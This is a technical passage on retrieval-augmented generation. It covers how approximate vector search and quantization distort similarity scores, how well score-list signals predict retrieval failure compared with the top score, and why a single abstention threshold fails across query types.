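The argument so far requires exact distances, but large systems often compress their embeddings to save memory. *OOD-DiskANN* (Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2022) reports that 100 million embeddings of 1,024 numbers each occupy 384 GB. Product quantization, a common form of compression, cuts each embedding into chunks and replaces each chunk with the closest match from a set of standard chunks. The set typically has 256 members, so one byte can record which standard chunk to use.

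The search now measures the distance from the question q to a reconstruction μ of the passage embedding, and not to the passage embedding p itself. Jaiswal and colleagues give the resulting error for one chunk, and the same formula holds for the whole embedding:

‖q − p‖² − ‖q − μ‖² = (p + μ − 2q) · (p − μ)

If this is positive, the passage looks closer than it is. If it is negative, the passage looks farther away.

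The query q = (1, 0) and the passage p = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.80 and a squared distance of 0.40. If compression causes p to be reconstructed as (0.9, 0.5), the squared distance falls to 0.26, and a system that converts distance to similarity with the formula for unit-length embeddings computes 0.87. If the reconstruction is (0.7, 0.7), the squared distance rises to 0.58 and the computed similarity falls to 0.71. Compression could therefore raise the passage's similarity above a threshold of 0.85 or lower it below a threshold of 0.75.

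Compression errors need not cancel out. Product quantization replaces each chunk of an embedding with a standard chunk, normally the average of a group of similar chunks. For a fixed question, the true squared distance to the chunks in a group is then larger, on average, than the estimate by the group's average squared distance from the standard chunk, so passages look too close on average. But a passage identical to the question has a true distance of zero, so compression can only make it look farther away. Scores based on dot products can also come out too low if compression shortens the embeddings. *RSLM* (Lenhardt, Dobos and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by restoring each reconstructed embedding to its original length.

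Many systems use compressed embeddings only to pick a shortlist, then rescore it more precisely. ScaNN, a partition index from Google, can rescore its shortlist with the original embeddings. The reported scores are then exact, and missing a closer passage can again only lower them. But compression can still keep the nearest passage off the shortlist. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that when queries differ from the indexed data, the true nearest neighbour may not be among the ten closest by compressed distance.

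The second scoring doesn't always use the original embeddings, so a developer should check what it does use. Lenhardt and colleagues report that it often uses representations with 8 or more bits per number, which may still be compressed. Even 8 bits can be too coarse if the compression is crude. In a test with 50 queries, *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that replacing exact search with HNSW on full-precision embeddings caused no measurable loss of quality in the top 10 or 20 results, while simple 8-bit compression reduced quality by about 8% to 18%.

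### Uneven recall across queries

Developers usually tune an index to an average recall, which can hide complete failures. Wang and colleagues tuned DiskANN and ScaNN to an average recall@10 of 0.9 on MS MARCO, with about 6,900 questions and 8.8 million passages. DiskANN returned none of the ten true nearest passages for 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.9% for ScaNN. DiskANN reached the same average because it returned all ten for 76.6% of questions.

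A language model then answered the questions from the retrieved passages, getting 74.0% right with DiskANN, 75.8% with ScaNN and 76.7% with exact search. In a related comparison, DiskANN needed an average recall of 0.96 to match the answer accuracy of ScaNN at 0.90. Questions with a recall of 0.4 kept more than 91% of the accuracy of exact search, but those with a recall of 0.1 kept only 40%.

If a search returns none of the ten nearest passages, its top score is too low, barring ties, by an amount that depends on what it returns instead. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis argue that the substitutes are usually almost as close, so recall overstates the harm. In experiments on five text collections, they replaced some of the ten nearest passages with the next nearest ones. Even at a recall of 0.4, the inverse of the mean ratio of returned to true distance stayed at 0.93 or higher. On the three collections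 with human-written answers, the grade that a language model gave the system's answers changed by less than 1%.

If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, a ratio of 0.93 would lower a top score of 0.82 only to about 0.81, which would rarely change the result of a threshold test. But the experiment used the mildest possible substitutes, and a real graph search can do much worse. Wang and colleagues examined searches of an image collection in which HNSW found at most three of the ten nearest neighbours. More than 41% of the results were not among the 100 nearest. For a partition index with equally poor recall, the figure was under 2%, because the index still searched the right neighbourhood. A false refusal like the one about the detergent drawer is therefore more likely with a graph index, even if both indexes have the same average recall.

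Misses are also more common for some queries than for others. In *VIBE*, Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) ranked queries by relative contrast, defined here as the average distance to the corpus divided by the distance to the 100th nearest neighbour. They tested indexes on arXiv abstracts, using settings that gave an average recall of at least 90%. The graph index Glass and the partition index LoRANN both had nearly 100% recall on the 100 queries with the highest contrast, but 81% and 73% respectively on the 100 with the lowest. Recall varied much less between the two groups for SymphonyQG, another graph index.

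This pattern is a problem for a threshold because low-contrast queries probably have true scores close to it already, where a small error is enough to cause a refusal. In many dimensions, the average distance to the corpus varies little between queries, so low contrast usually means that even the nearest passages are fairly far away.

### Queries unlike the indexed data

ANN researchers call a query out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the indexed embeddings. The clearest examples are text queries used to search images or video. Models such as CLIP place text and images in one space, but mostly in separate regions, so a query can be out-of-distribution in this sense even if the collection contains exactly what the user wants.

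In 2022, Jaiswal and colleagues found that queries distributed differently from the indexed data took about ten times as long as ordinary ones to reach the same recall on two text-to-image collections. They traced the slowdown to two causes. The nearest neighbours of these queries are scattered, so they fall into many partitions and have few links to one another. Compression is also less accurate for these queries because its standard chunks are fitted to the indexed data.

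In *RoarGraph*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the loss on three collections, probing the 50 closest partitions of an IVF index each time. When the queries were images or video frames like the indexed data, recall@10 was above 0.97 on all three. The table gives the results for text queries. Its last column compares their median distance to the true nearest neighbour with that of the image and video-frame queries.

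| Collection | Recall@10 for text queries | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-Image | 0.91 | 2.1 times as far |
| LAION (images) | 0.20 | 5.3 times as far |
| WebVid (video) | 0.52 | 11.3 times as far |

Text queries would therefore get lower scores even with exact search, and a threshold set for image queries would reject many of them. Approximate search lowers the scores further when it misses the nearest neighbors.

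Wu and colleagues explain how a graph built for one kind of data can misdirect another kind of query. Developers build the graph from distances between indexed items, but the search chooses which links to follow by distance from the query. Their example measures closeness by dot product, so a larger value means two items are closer. An item x = (0.6, 0.6) has room for one link, either to u = (1, 0) or to v = (0, 2). Both u and v link to t = (2, 0). The dot product of x with u is 0.6 and with v is 1.2, so x links to v.

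The nearest item to the query q = (3, 1) is t, with a dot product of 6. A search of width 1 starts at x, which scores 2.4. The link from x leads to v, which scores only 2, so the search discards v and returns x. If x had linked to u, which scores 3, the search would have continued to t. A search of width 2 would also have found t, because it would have kept v and followed its link to t.

Real data may require a much wider search. Wu and colleagues ran 2,048 text queries against WebVid with three standard graph indexes at a search width of 32. The indexes found none of the ten nearest neighbours for between 11.4% and 13.6% of the queries. On CC3M, another collection with text queries, they found none for fewer than 1% of the queries, but found all ten for at most 40.7%. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the collection, even when the type of query is the same.

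Newer indexes use a sample of past queries to improve the links. On CC3M, three of them found at least one true neighbour for about 99% of queries at the same width. Wu and colleagues' index, MATRIX, also learns where each search should start. At equal recall, it handled up to 2.97 times as many queries per second as the fastest earlier index of this kind.

### Text questions and text passages

The figures for images and video probably overstate the problem for a system that searches text with text. The same model usually embeds both the questions and the passages, so they lie closer together. They can still differ, because questions are shorter and some models add an instruction to the question but not to the passages.

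Jääsaari and colleagues measured this difference for HotpotQA questions and 5.2 million passages. The Fréchet distance between the questions and the passages was 0.53, compared with 0.04 between two samples of passages. This was one of the two weakest shifts among their eight out-of-distribution datasets, but it still slowed general-purpose indexes. Jaiswal and colleagues also tested short queries against web advertisements, and found that using sample queries to build the graph made almost no difference. This suggests that the original graph already suited these queries.

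The MS MARCO results show directly that approximate text search can also miss all of a query's nearest neighbours. At the same average recall of 0.9, DiskANN found none of the ten nearest neighbours for 4.8% of the MS MARCO questions, compared with 2.1% of text queries on an image collection. Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that could search 21 million Wikipedia passages several times per question, using exact search or one of two approximate indexes with an average recall@5 of about 0.91. Counting only answers based on retrieved text, the agent's accuracy was 55.5% with exact search, 54.2% with a partition index and 53.0% with HNSW.

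Small tests can easily miss failures this rare. If 1% of searches fail completely, a test with 50 queries has a 61% chance of including none of them. The test in *Practical RAG Evaluation* therefore does not rule out occasional severe failures. Many benchmarks also use held-out items from the collection as queries, as Jääsaari and colleagues do for their in-distribution datasets. Recall measured with passages as queries may overstate recall for users' questions.

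These studies measure recall, distance ratios and answer accuracy, but not how many refusals approximate search adds under a threshold. The 4.8% for DiskANN can't serve as an estimate, because some of those questions would still pass the threshold and others would fail it even with exact search. A question can also get a falsely low score if the search finds nine of its ten nearest passages but misses the nearest one. A developer has to measure the effect on their own system.

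### A second search before refusing

The direction of the error makes this fairly cheap. With exact distances, any question that passes the threshold would also pass it with exact search, so the system only needs to recheck the others:

1. Run the normal search and continue to the language model if the top score reaches the threshold.
2. Otherwise, repeat the search with a greater width, with more partitions or over the whole corpus.
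3. Refuse because of low similarity only if the new top score is also below the threshold.
4. Log both scores, both search settings and whether the decision changed.

This procedure follows from the inequality above and the measured failures, but no study described here tests it. With the same index and entry point, a wider search inspects everything the narrower one did and possibly more, so the top score can't fall. If the system scores passages with compressed embeddings, it should rescore the shortlist with the originals before applying the threshold, because a compressed score may pass by mistake.

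Wang and colleagues report that, on an image collection, one HNSW index handled about 4,000 queries per second and found at least three of the ten nearest neighbours for roughly 99% of them. With a search width of 4,096, the share rose to 99.88%, but the speed fell to 451 queries per second, so each search took about nine times as long. Using the wider search for every query would be wasteful. Repeating only the queries that fall below the threshold would take less time, but if those were 10% of queries, total search time would still increase by about 90%.

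Even at that width, some searches stopped in the wrong part of the graph and missed the closest passage. Only an exact search can rule out a miss. Exact search may be fast enough to use from the start on a corpus of tens of thousands of passages, but on a very large corpus, the system might reserve it for questions that remain below the threshold after the wider search.

Predicting each query's difficulty in advance can also save time. In *Pre-Execution Plan Selection for Approximate Vector Search*, Ramanatha, Singh and Ramanath (2026) trained a small neural network to predict which index settings would be good enough for a query, based on its position in embedding space. When they required the search to find at least 70 of the 100 nearest neighbours for 90% of queries, choosing settings per query reduced the median search effort to 0.59 times that of the best fixed setting. When they required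 90 of the 100 neighbours, however, many queries fell short with every setting they had built. Such predictions can make the first search more efficient, but they don't replace an exact search before a refusal.

Rewriting the question does not reliably correct errors from approximate search, because the new query goes through the same index with the same settings. The Wikipedia agent often tried a new query when its first search failed, but two-thirds of these retries didn't find relevant documents.

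If the log shows that the second search almost never changes a decision, the developer can drop it. If it often does, the normal search is too narrow, or the index handles a certain type of question poorly. The log omits questions that passed the threshold with the wrong passage, so the developer should also run exact searches on a random sample of all questions.

A better search cannot help if the nearest passage doesn't contain the answer. On MS MARCO, approximate search with DiskANN lowered answer accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, but 23.3% of the answers were wrong even with exact search. Searching more widely can also turn a correct refusal into a wrong answer. If a user asks how fast the Model 400 spins, a narrow search might miss the passage on the Model 300's spin speeds and return a score below the threshold. A wider search would find that passage, raise the score above the threshold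 and give the language model figures for the wrong machine.

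## How well retrieval scores predict failure in tests

A score threshold is useful only if top scores are higher when a search succeeds than when it fails. An exact search doesn't guarantee this, because it only ensures that the top score belongs to the nearest passage. Researchers can test it by running queries whose relevant passages they already know, marking the failed searches, and measuring how well the score separates failures from successes.

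Query performance prediction, a field that long predates RAG, estimates how well a search worked for a particular query when nobody has judged the results. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft published an early method in 2002. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) describes one traditional use, deciding whether to expand a query with extra terms. The designer of a RAG system can use the same kind of prediction to decide whether the system should answer.

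### Signals from the whole list of scores

Many of these predictors use the scores of all the top k passages. Write μ for the mean of those k scores. Four common signals are:

- **Score gap:** s1 − sk, the top score minus the k-th score.
- **Standard deviation:** σ = √[((s1 − μ)² + ... + (sk − μ)²) / k], which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean.
- **Normalised query commitment (NQC):** σ divided by the mean of the scores, ignoring any minus signs. The original version from 2012 divides by a score for the whole corpus instead.
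- **Top score times standard deviation:** s1 × σ.

Suppose a system answers questions from a washing-machine manual. One user asks how to open the door after a power cut. The passage on the emergency release scores 0.80, and the next four passages, which are about other things, each score 0.60. Another user asks how long the steam programme takes. The machine has no steam programme, but five passages on other programmes score 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76.

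| Signal | Door question | Steam question |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score gap | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| NQC | 0.125 | 0.018 |
| Top score × standard deviation | 0.064 | 0.011 |

A threshold on the top score must treat these two questions alike, while a threshold on any of the other signals can separate them.

InfoNCE training is another reason to expect the gap to predict failure better than the top score does. The InfoNCE loss stays the same when all of a question's scores shift by the same amount. Adding 0.05 to all five door scores would raise the top score to 0.85, but the gap and the standard deviation would not change.

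The gap can still mislead in both directions. If several passages answer the question, they all score highly and the gap is small. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, a thesis from the Czech Technical University, shows two successful searches of this kind, with gaps of 0.034 and 0.019 between the first and tenth results. The gap can also be large when the top passage is wrong. The question about the Model 400's spin speed probably produces a large gap, because the manual's only passage on spin speeds describes the Model 300.

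### The Magnitude Mirage

Holdcroft and colleagues tested the top score, these four signals and a variant of the standard deviation on 28 public datasets. Four come from BEIR, a benchmark of ordinary semantic search. Twelve come from TEMPO, where a relevant document must also satisfy a condition about time, and twelve from BRIGHT, where finding the right document takes logical reasoning. The 11 retrievers were BM25, seven general embedding models and three models trained for reasoning. A search counted as a success if at least one of the top 25 results was relevant.

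The table gives the AUROC of the top score and of the gap for six of the retrievers.

| Retriever | BEIR: top score | BEIR: gap | TEMPO: top score | TEMPO: gap | BRIGHT: top score | BRIGHT: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.472 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| BGE | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.626 | 0.701 | 0.538 | 0.608 |
| SFR | 0.754 | 0.790 | 0.649 | 0.671 | 0.553 | 0.623 |
| Qwen | 0.698 | 0.787 | 0.536 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.653 |
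| Instructor-Large | 0.583 | 0.724 | 0.563 | 0.664 | 0.534 | 0.619 |
| ReasonIR | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.520 | 0.611 |

On ordinary semantic search, the top score is a fair signal of failure for some models and a poor one for others, but on logical reasoning it is poor for all of them. Across the 11 retrievers, the top score's AUROC on BRIGHT ranged from 0.520 to 0.611, while the gap's AUROC ranged from 0.605 to 0.653.

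The top-score figures for BGE need some caution because, on all three benchmarks, they are identical whether success means a relevant result in the top 5, 10, 25 or 50. Identical figures are very unlikely, since the looser definitions turn some failures into successes, and the figures for every other retriever change. SFR's similar result on BEIR suggests that BGE's 0.749 is at least plausible.

Holdcroft and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset and then averaged the results, so a low average cannot be explained by different datasets needing different thresholds, as biology questions and programming puzzles might. AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, and on many of the BRIGHT datasets successes and failures had nearly the same range of top scores. A developer who tuned a separate threshold for each of those datasets would gain very little.

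A single dataset can still mix questions that need different thresholds, and this mixing lowers the AUROC too. The gap predicts success better than the top score does, which suggests that some mixing is happening. Both come from the same lists of scores, so the lists contain information about success that the top score alone lacks.

Results also varied widely across datasets. Averaged over retrievers, the top score predicted failure reasonably well on LeetCode programming problems (AUROC 0.670) but slightly worse than chance on biology (0.452). The gap outperformed the top score on 23 of the 28 datasets, by the most on one set of mathematical questions (0.770 against 0.523). On TEMPO's legal questions, the top score tended to be higher for failed searches than for successful ones (0.404), and the gap was no better than chance (0.511).

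Dropping the top score usually matters much more than which alternative a developer picks. For BGE on BRIGHT, all five alternatives fell between 0.608 and 0.615, compared with 0.538 for the top score. The main exception was BM25 on TEMPO, where NQC reached 0.602 and the gap reached only 0.526.

The gap is a better signal but still a weak one, with an average AUROC of only 0.62 on BRIGHT. The definition of success is also lenient, because one relevant document among 25 may not be enough to answer the question, and many systems pass only the first few results to the language model.

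### From relevant passages to right answers

Holdcroft and colleagues therefore also tested whether the scores predict correct answers. For each of 1,384 BRIGHT questions, they gave the top five documents to the language model Qwen3.6-27B and told it not to refuse to answer. GPT-4o then graded each answer against the documents known to be relevant. They simulated abstention by ranking the questions by confidence and keeping only the answers to the top 10%, 25% or 50%.

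| Coverage | Right answers, chosen by gap | Right answers, chosen by top score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.1% | 65.8% |
| 25% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

Refusing nine questions in ten based on the top score raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Refusing the same share based on the gap raised it by 10.6 points, but about a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, a system following Chow's rule should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right, and even the most confident tenth of answers averaged less than that.

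The paper's text gives the number of retrievers in this test as 11, but its detailed results list 14. The correct number is probably 14, because the stated total of 19,376 pairs of questions and retrievers is 14 × 1,384.

The average AUROC for predicting correct answers was 0.513 using the top score and 0.573 using the gap. Both were lower than the AUROCs for predicting retrieval success.

The most extreme case was the Qwen2 embedding model, where only 39.1% of answers were right among the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, compared with 65.8% for all questions. Choosing the 10% by gap instead gave 76.8%. The top score did better than the gap with RaDeR, by 72.5% to 66.7%, and with BM25, by less than a point. Each 10% group has only about 138 questions, so a difference of a few points for one retriever could be chance, but the 38-point difference for Qwen2 is too large for that.

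This test seems to rank all 1,384 questions together, regardless of subject. The top score may therefore do poorly here partly because typical scores differ between subjects, which a separate threshold for each subject could correct. The results within each dataset are better evidence that the top score itself is uninformative.

### Questions that need several passages

Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, studied questions that need facts from two or more passages. The down-jacket question is one example, since it needs two passages from the manual. Bacellar used a much stricter definition of success, which required every needed passage to be in the top five.

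The main system searches twice. It uses the results of the first search to write follow-up queries, searches again, and has a language model judge 20 candidate passages. Bacellar's predictor then uses nine features:

1. the top score of the first search
2. the difference between its first and second scores
3. the mean of its top three scores
4. its entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the list
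5. its lift, the top score divided by the mean of the top 50
6. the top score of the second search
7. the difference between the second search's first and second scores
8. the second search's entropy
9. the number of words in the question

A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known outcomes, combines the retrieval scores into an estimated probability of success. Calculating this probability takes less than a millisecond and needs no further call to a language model.

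On the MuSiQue benchmark, the system failed to find all the needed passages for 39.5% of the test questions. When it answered only the half that the full model rated most likely to succeed, the failure rate fell to 20.6%. Choosing by a single feature, lift, achieved most of this improvement, with a failure rate of 23.3%. With half of the 514 test questions answered, the difference between lift alone and the full model is about seven failures.

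Bacellar's main measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly the success rate among answered questions, averaged over all levels of coverage. Unlike with AUROC, a random score gets about the overall success rate instead of 0.5, so each row of the table has to be compared with its own random baseline. The rows marked "embeddings only" use a simpler system without the language-model judge.

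| Test | Failures with no abstention | Random | Top score | Question length | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, with judge | 39.5% | 0.576 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.790 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, with judge | 14.5% | 0.841 | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| HoVer, embeddings only | 31.7% | 0.661 | 0.839 | 0.742 | 0.873 |
| MuSiQue, embeddings only | 62.1% | 0.366 | 0.510 | 0.426 | 0.556 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, embeddings only | 58.3% | 0.402 | 0.480 | 0.526 | 0.649 |

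The top score achieves more than four-fifths of the full model's improvement over random choice on HoVer, a set of factual claims that each need two to four supporting passages. It achieves a similar proportion on MuSiQue with the judge. Bacellar presents the study as reaching the same conclusion as Holdcroft and colleagues, but the top score does considerably better in these results than in the ones on BRIGHT.

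The top score's result on MuSiQue may be too low. Bacellar also tested a version that raises the top score to a power, which cannot change the order of positive scores and so should leave the area under the curve unchanged. The two areas are identical in four of the five tests, but on MuSiQue with the judge they are 0.751 and 0.774, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA with the judge, the number of words in the question predicts success as well as the full model does, so the retrieval scores add nothing measurable. Longer questions tend to need more steps, and each step is another chance to miss a passage. This result also weakens Bacellar's evidence that the predictor transfers to new data. A model fitted on MuSiQue scored 0.942 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, almost as high as one fitted there, but both could be relying mainly on question length.

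No single feature was the most useful in every test. Removing question length hurt the model most on MuSiQue with the judge, while removing the mean of the top three scores hurt it most on HoVer. Even a good combination of features still needs a threshold, and in Bacellar's repeated splits of the data, a threshold chosen to meet a target failure rate usually missed that target on new questions.

### What the information theorem requires

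Bacellar also proves a theorem about when abstention can help at all. Let y be 1 if the search succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let φ be the list of features. Their mutual information, I(y; φ), measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about success. The theorem states that the best score one could compute from the features beats random abstention if and only if

I(y; φ) > 0.

The proof has two cases. If the mutual information is zero, the probability of success doesn't depend on the features, so choosing questions by their features doesn't change the success rate. If the mutual information is above zero, the probability of success varies with the features, so some questions have an above-average chance of success, and answering only those beats the average.

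This condition is very weak. Suppose half of all questions succeed 61% of the time, the other half succeed 60% of the time, and a feature shows which half a question belongs to. The mutual information is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, but it is above zero, so the theorem applies. Refusing the worse half raises the success rate from 60.5% to 61%, which is too small a gain to justify losing half the coverage.

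The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a logistic regression fitted on 500 questions will find the best score, or that thresholding any one feature will work. Bacellar uses the theorem to explain why failures are easier to predict in the system with a judge than in the one with only embeddings. But that explanation depends on how much information there is, and the theorem only shows whether there is any.

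### Trained predictors

Veselý's predictor, GeneralQPP, uses 24 features. Fifteen describe the shape of the score list, four compare it with the scores of the whole corpus, and five describe the question's text, such as its length and whether it contains digits. The main test was ViDoRe V3, a benchmark of 14,514 queries that search images of document pages in eight domains, including finance, energy and physics. A search succeeded if a page sufficient to answer the query appeared in the top ten.

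GeneralQPP reached an average AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.835 for a pool of 18 classical features, 0.643 for four score features from *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), and 0.593 for the top score alone. Veselý also had a local language model, Qwen3.5-35B, judge whether the retrieved pages were sufficient. It reached 0.649 and took 6.3 seconds per query, compared with 2 milliseconds for GeneralQPP. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026), a conference paper from the same project, reports the same results for GeneralQPP, the classical pool and the language model.

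The comparison with the judge is tilted towards GeneralQPP, because Veselý trained a separate version for each domain on more than a thousand labelled queries from that domain, while the judge had only a prompt with three examples. A single version for all eight domains had an AUROC of 0.771, and a version tested on a domain left out of its training had 0.706. The 0.706 figure is the relevant one for a developer with no labelled queries, and it is only modestly better than the judge's.

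A smaller test is closer to the problem of missing answers. Veselý took 517 pages of Czech regulations on nuclear safety and had GPT-4o write 1,010 questions that the pages answer and 500 that they don't. The unanswerable questions stay close to the subject, and some cite a decree missing from the collection, much as a user of the washing-machine manual might ask about the Model 400.

The top score separated answerable from unanswerable questions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.489, while GeneralQPP reached 0.949. With thresholds set to accept 90% of the directly worded answerable questions, GeneralQPP accepted 12 of 100 unanswerable ones and the judge accepted 28. The AUROC of 0.489 means that top scores were not generally lower for unanswerable questions, which conflicts with part of Veselý's explanation that these questions produce scores that are both low and flat. GeneralQPP's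 signal must therefore come from something other than a low top score.

Some of the predictor's performance may come from the wording of the questions. GPT-4o wrote the two groups under different instructions, and a trained predictor could learn the style of the unanswerable ones. Wording cannot explain all of the performance, because an older set of six score features, which reflects the question's text only through its length, still reached 0.908. Real users' questions would be a better test, and Veselý calls this the most important missing check.

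### Different collections, different results

Results were far worse on a much larger corpus. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, started with questions that a BM25 search of 21 million Wikipedia passages could answer, then made them unanswerable by deleting the articles with the answers. They trained a logistic regression on 14 statistics of the BM25 score list, including the top score, the gaps and the standard deviations. They set its threshold so that it would refuse at most 5% of answerable questions in a calibration set.

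When the language model Qwen3-8B wrote the search queries, the predictor identified only 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA. Replacing the BM25 scores with cosine similarities from an embedding model lowered these figures to 13.6% and 29.7%, though the predictor also refused slightly fewer answerable questions.

Corpus size probably explains much of the contrast with the Czech regulations. Deleting a Wikipedia article leaves thousands of others on related subjects, and the best matches among them can produce scores that look like those from a successful retrieval. A collection of 517 pages has fewer close substitutes. The limit on false refusals was also stricter, which means any predictor catches fewer failures.

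Chifu and colleagues compared predictors on four older test collections and found that performance depended most on the collection. They measured the correlation between each predictor and the quality of the ranking, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With BM25 as the search method, the correlation for the predictor NQC was 0.354 on a collection of news and government text and 0.380 on one of government web pages, but 0.067 and −0.010 on two collections of general web pages. Differences between collections accounted for about 41% of the variation in the correlations, and differences between search methods accounted for about 2%.

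Researchers even disagree about whether a small or a large spread in retrieval scores indicates a good query. Chifu and colleagues favor a small spread, because relevant documents should have similar scores. Holdcroft and colleagues and Veselý expect a large one, because a relevant document should stand out. The positive correlations on the news and government collections support the large spread, but both arguments are reasonable, and the number of relevant documents per query could decide which one applies. Developers should therefore test a predictor on the collection where it will run.

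### Where the top score works and where it doesn't

The table lists average AUROCs from the tests that report them. The last column gives the gap for the tests by Holdcroft and colleagues, and GeneralQPP for Veselý's tests.

| Test | What counts as success | Top score | Other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic search (BEIR) | A relevant document in the top 25 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Conditions about time (TEMPO) | A relevant document in the top 25 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
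| Logical reasoning (BRIGHT) | A relevant document in the top 25 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Logical reasoning (BRIGHT) | A right answer | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Page images (ViDoRe) | A sufficient page in the top 10 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Czech regulations | The corpus contains the answer | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Retrieval distance works best for recognising questions unrelated to the documents being searched, such as the off-topic ones in the Harry Potter study. It is also useful for ordinary semantic search with a suitable embedding model, and for claims like those in HoVer. A threshold is a reasonable first filter in these cases, though it will make many mistakes.

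The signal is weak when a document must satisfy a condition about time, and for the page images in ViDoRe. It is close to chance on average for logical reasoning questions, and at chance for predicting right answers to those questions and for detecting that a nearby regulation is missing from the collection. Moving the threshold would help very little in these last three cases. The rest of the score list often contains more information, but the best results depend on labelled queries from the same collection.

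These figures average over very different questions. *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (2023) found that, for two embedding-based retrievers, query type accounts for much of the variation in search performance. A predictor could work well for some types and much worse for others in the same collection.

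## Why one threshold cannot serve every type of query

A threshold can fail even when the top score separates successes from failures perfectly within every type of query. The reason is that Chow's rule gives each type its own cut-off. Write η_t(s) for the chance of success among queries of type t whose top score is s, and suppose it rises with s. The best cut-off for that type, τ_t, is the lowest score for which

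η_t(τ_t) ≥ 1 − c

where c is, as before, the cost of abstaining. One threshold is best for all types only if these cut-offs coincide, or if no queries score between them.

A shared threshold τ makes the wrong choice between answering and refusing for every query of type t that scores between τ and that type's best threshold, τ_t. Each wrong choice adds an extra loss of |η − (1 − c)| on average, and queries outside that range add none. The total extra loss is small if few queries fall in the range, or if answering and refusing them are about equally good.

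If η_t barely changes with the score, the system should answer every query of type t when the success rate for that type is at least 1 − c, and refuse them all otherwise.

### Perfect scores on different scales

Suppose users of the washing-machine manual ask two types of question. Type A repeats the manual's own terms, and type B describes a problem in everyday words. Type A questions score 0.90 when the manual has the answer and 0.80 when it doesn't. Type B questions score 0.70 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.85 for type A and 0.65 for type B gets every decision right. No single threshold can, because type A questions the manual doesn't answer score higher than type B questions it does.

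| Single threshold | Type A | Type B | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | All decisions right | Refuses everything | 75% |
| 0.75 | Answers everything | Refuses everything | 50% |
| 0.65 | Answers everything | All decisions right | 75% |

The single thresholds 0.65 and 0.85 tie at 75%, but their total penalties differ. Suppose a refusal has a penalty of c = 0.2 and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. Over 100 questions, a threshold of 0.85 produces 75 refusals, for a total penalty of 15, while 0.65 produces 25 wrong answers and 25 refusals, for a total of 30. The best single threshold is therefore 0.85, but with it the system refuses everyone who asks in everyday words. Separate thresholds for each type of query produce 50 refusals, all correct, for a total penalty of 10.

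The AUROC is 1.0 within each type but only 0.75 for the two types together, because an answerable type B question (0.70) scores below an unanswerable type A question (0.80).

A third type in this example, type C, consists of questions that name a model number, which score 0.78 whether or not the manual covers that model. If all six groups are the same size, separate cut-offs get 83% of decisions right and the best single threshold gets 67%. The pooled AUROC falls to 0.61. A reader can't tell from that figure alone that two types need their own cut-offs while the third, like many of the reasoning questions in BRIGHT, needs a different signal.

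Pooling query types can also make a score look better than it is. Suppose all questions about cleaning score 0.80 and the manual contains answers to 90% of them, while all questions about repairs score 0.60 and the manual contains answers to 10%. With equal numbers of each, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, but within each subject it is 0.5 because every question has the same score. The score separates the two subjects but not the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones within each, so a developer should compute AUROC for each type as well as for the whole test set.

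### When only the share of answerable queries differs

Two types can need different cut-offs even if their scores behave identically. Suppose that answerable queries have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁ = 0.80, that unanswerable ones have mean μ₀ = 0.70, and that both have a standard deviation of σ = 0.05. Assume also that the system gives a right answer whenever the corpus contains one. If a share π of the queries is answerable, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a query with score s is answerable:

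[π / (1 − π)] × exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)(s − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) / σ²]

Chow's rule requires odds of at least (1 − c)/c. Solving for s gives the cut-off:

τ = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + [σ² / (μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln[ ((1 − c)/c) × ((1 − π)/π) ]

With c = 0.1, this becomes 0.75 + 0.025 × ln[9(1 − π)/π]. The table gives the cut-off for three types of query and shows what happens if the system uses the first type's cut-off for all three.

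| Share answerable | Best cut-off | Wrong answers among those given, at 0.75 | Answerable queries refused at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | 2% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.805 | 16% | 54% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 43% | 79% |

For the type with 20% answerable, a threshold of 0.75 costs about 0.20 per query. Refusing every query would cost only 0.10.

The AUROC is 0.92 for all three types because it is calculated by comparing successes with failures in pairs, so it does not depend on how common each is. A developer who checks only AUROC would conclude that the types behave alike.

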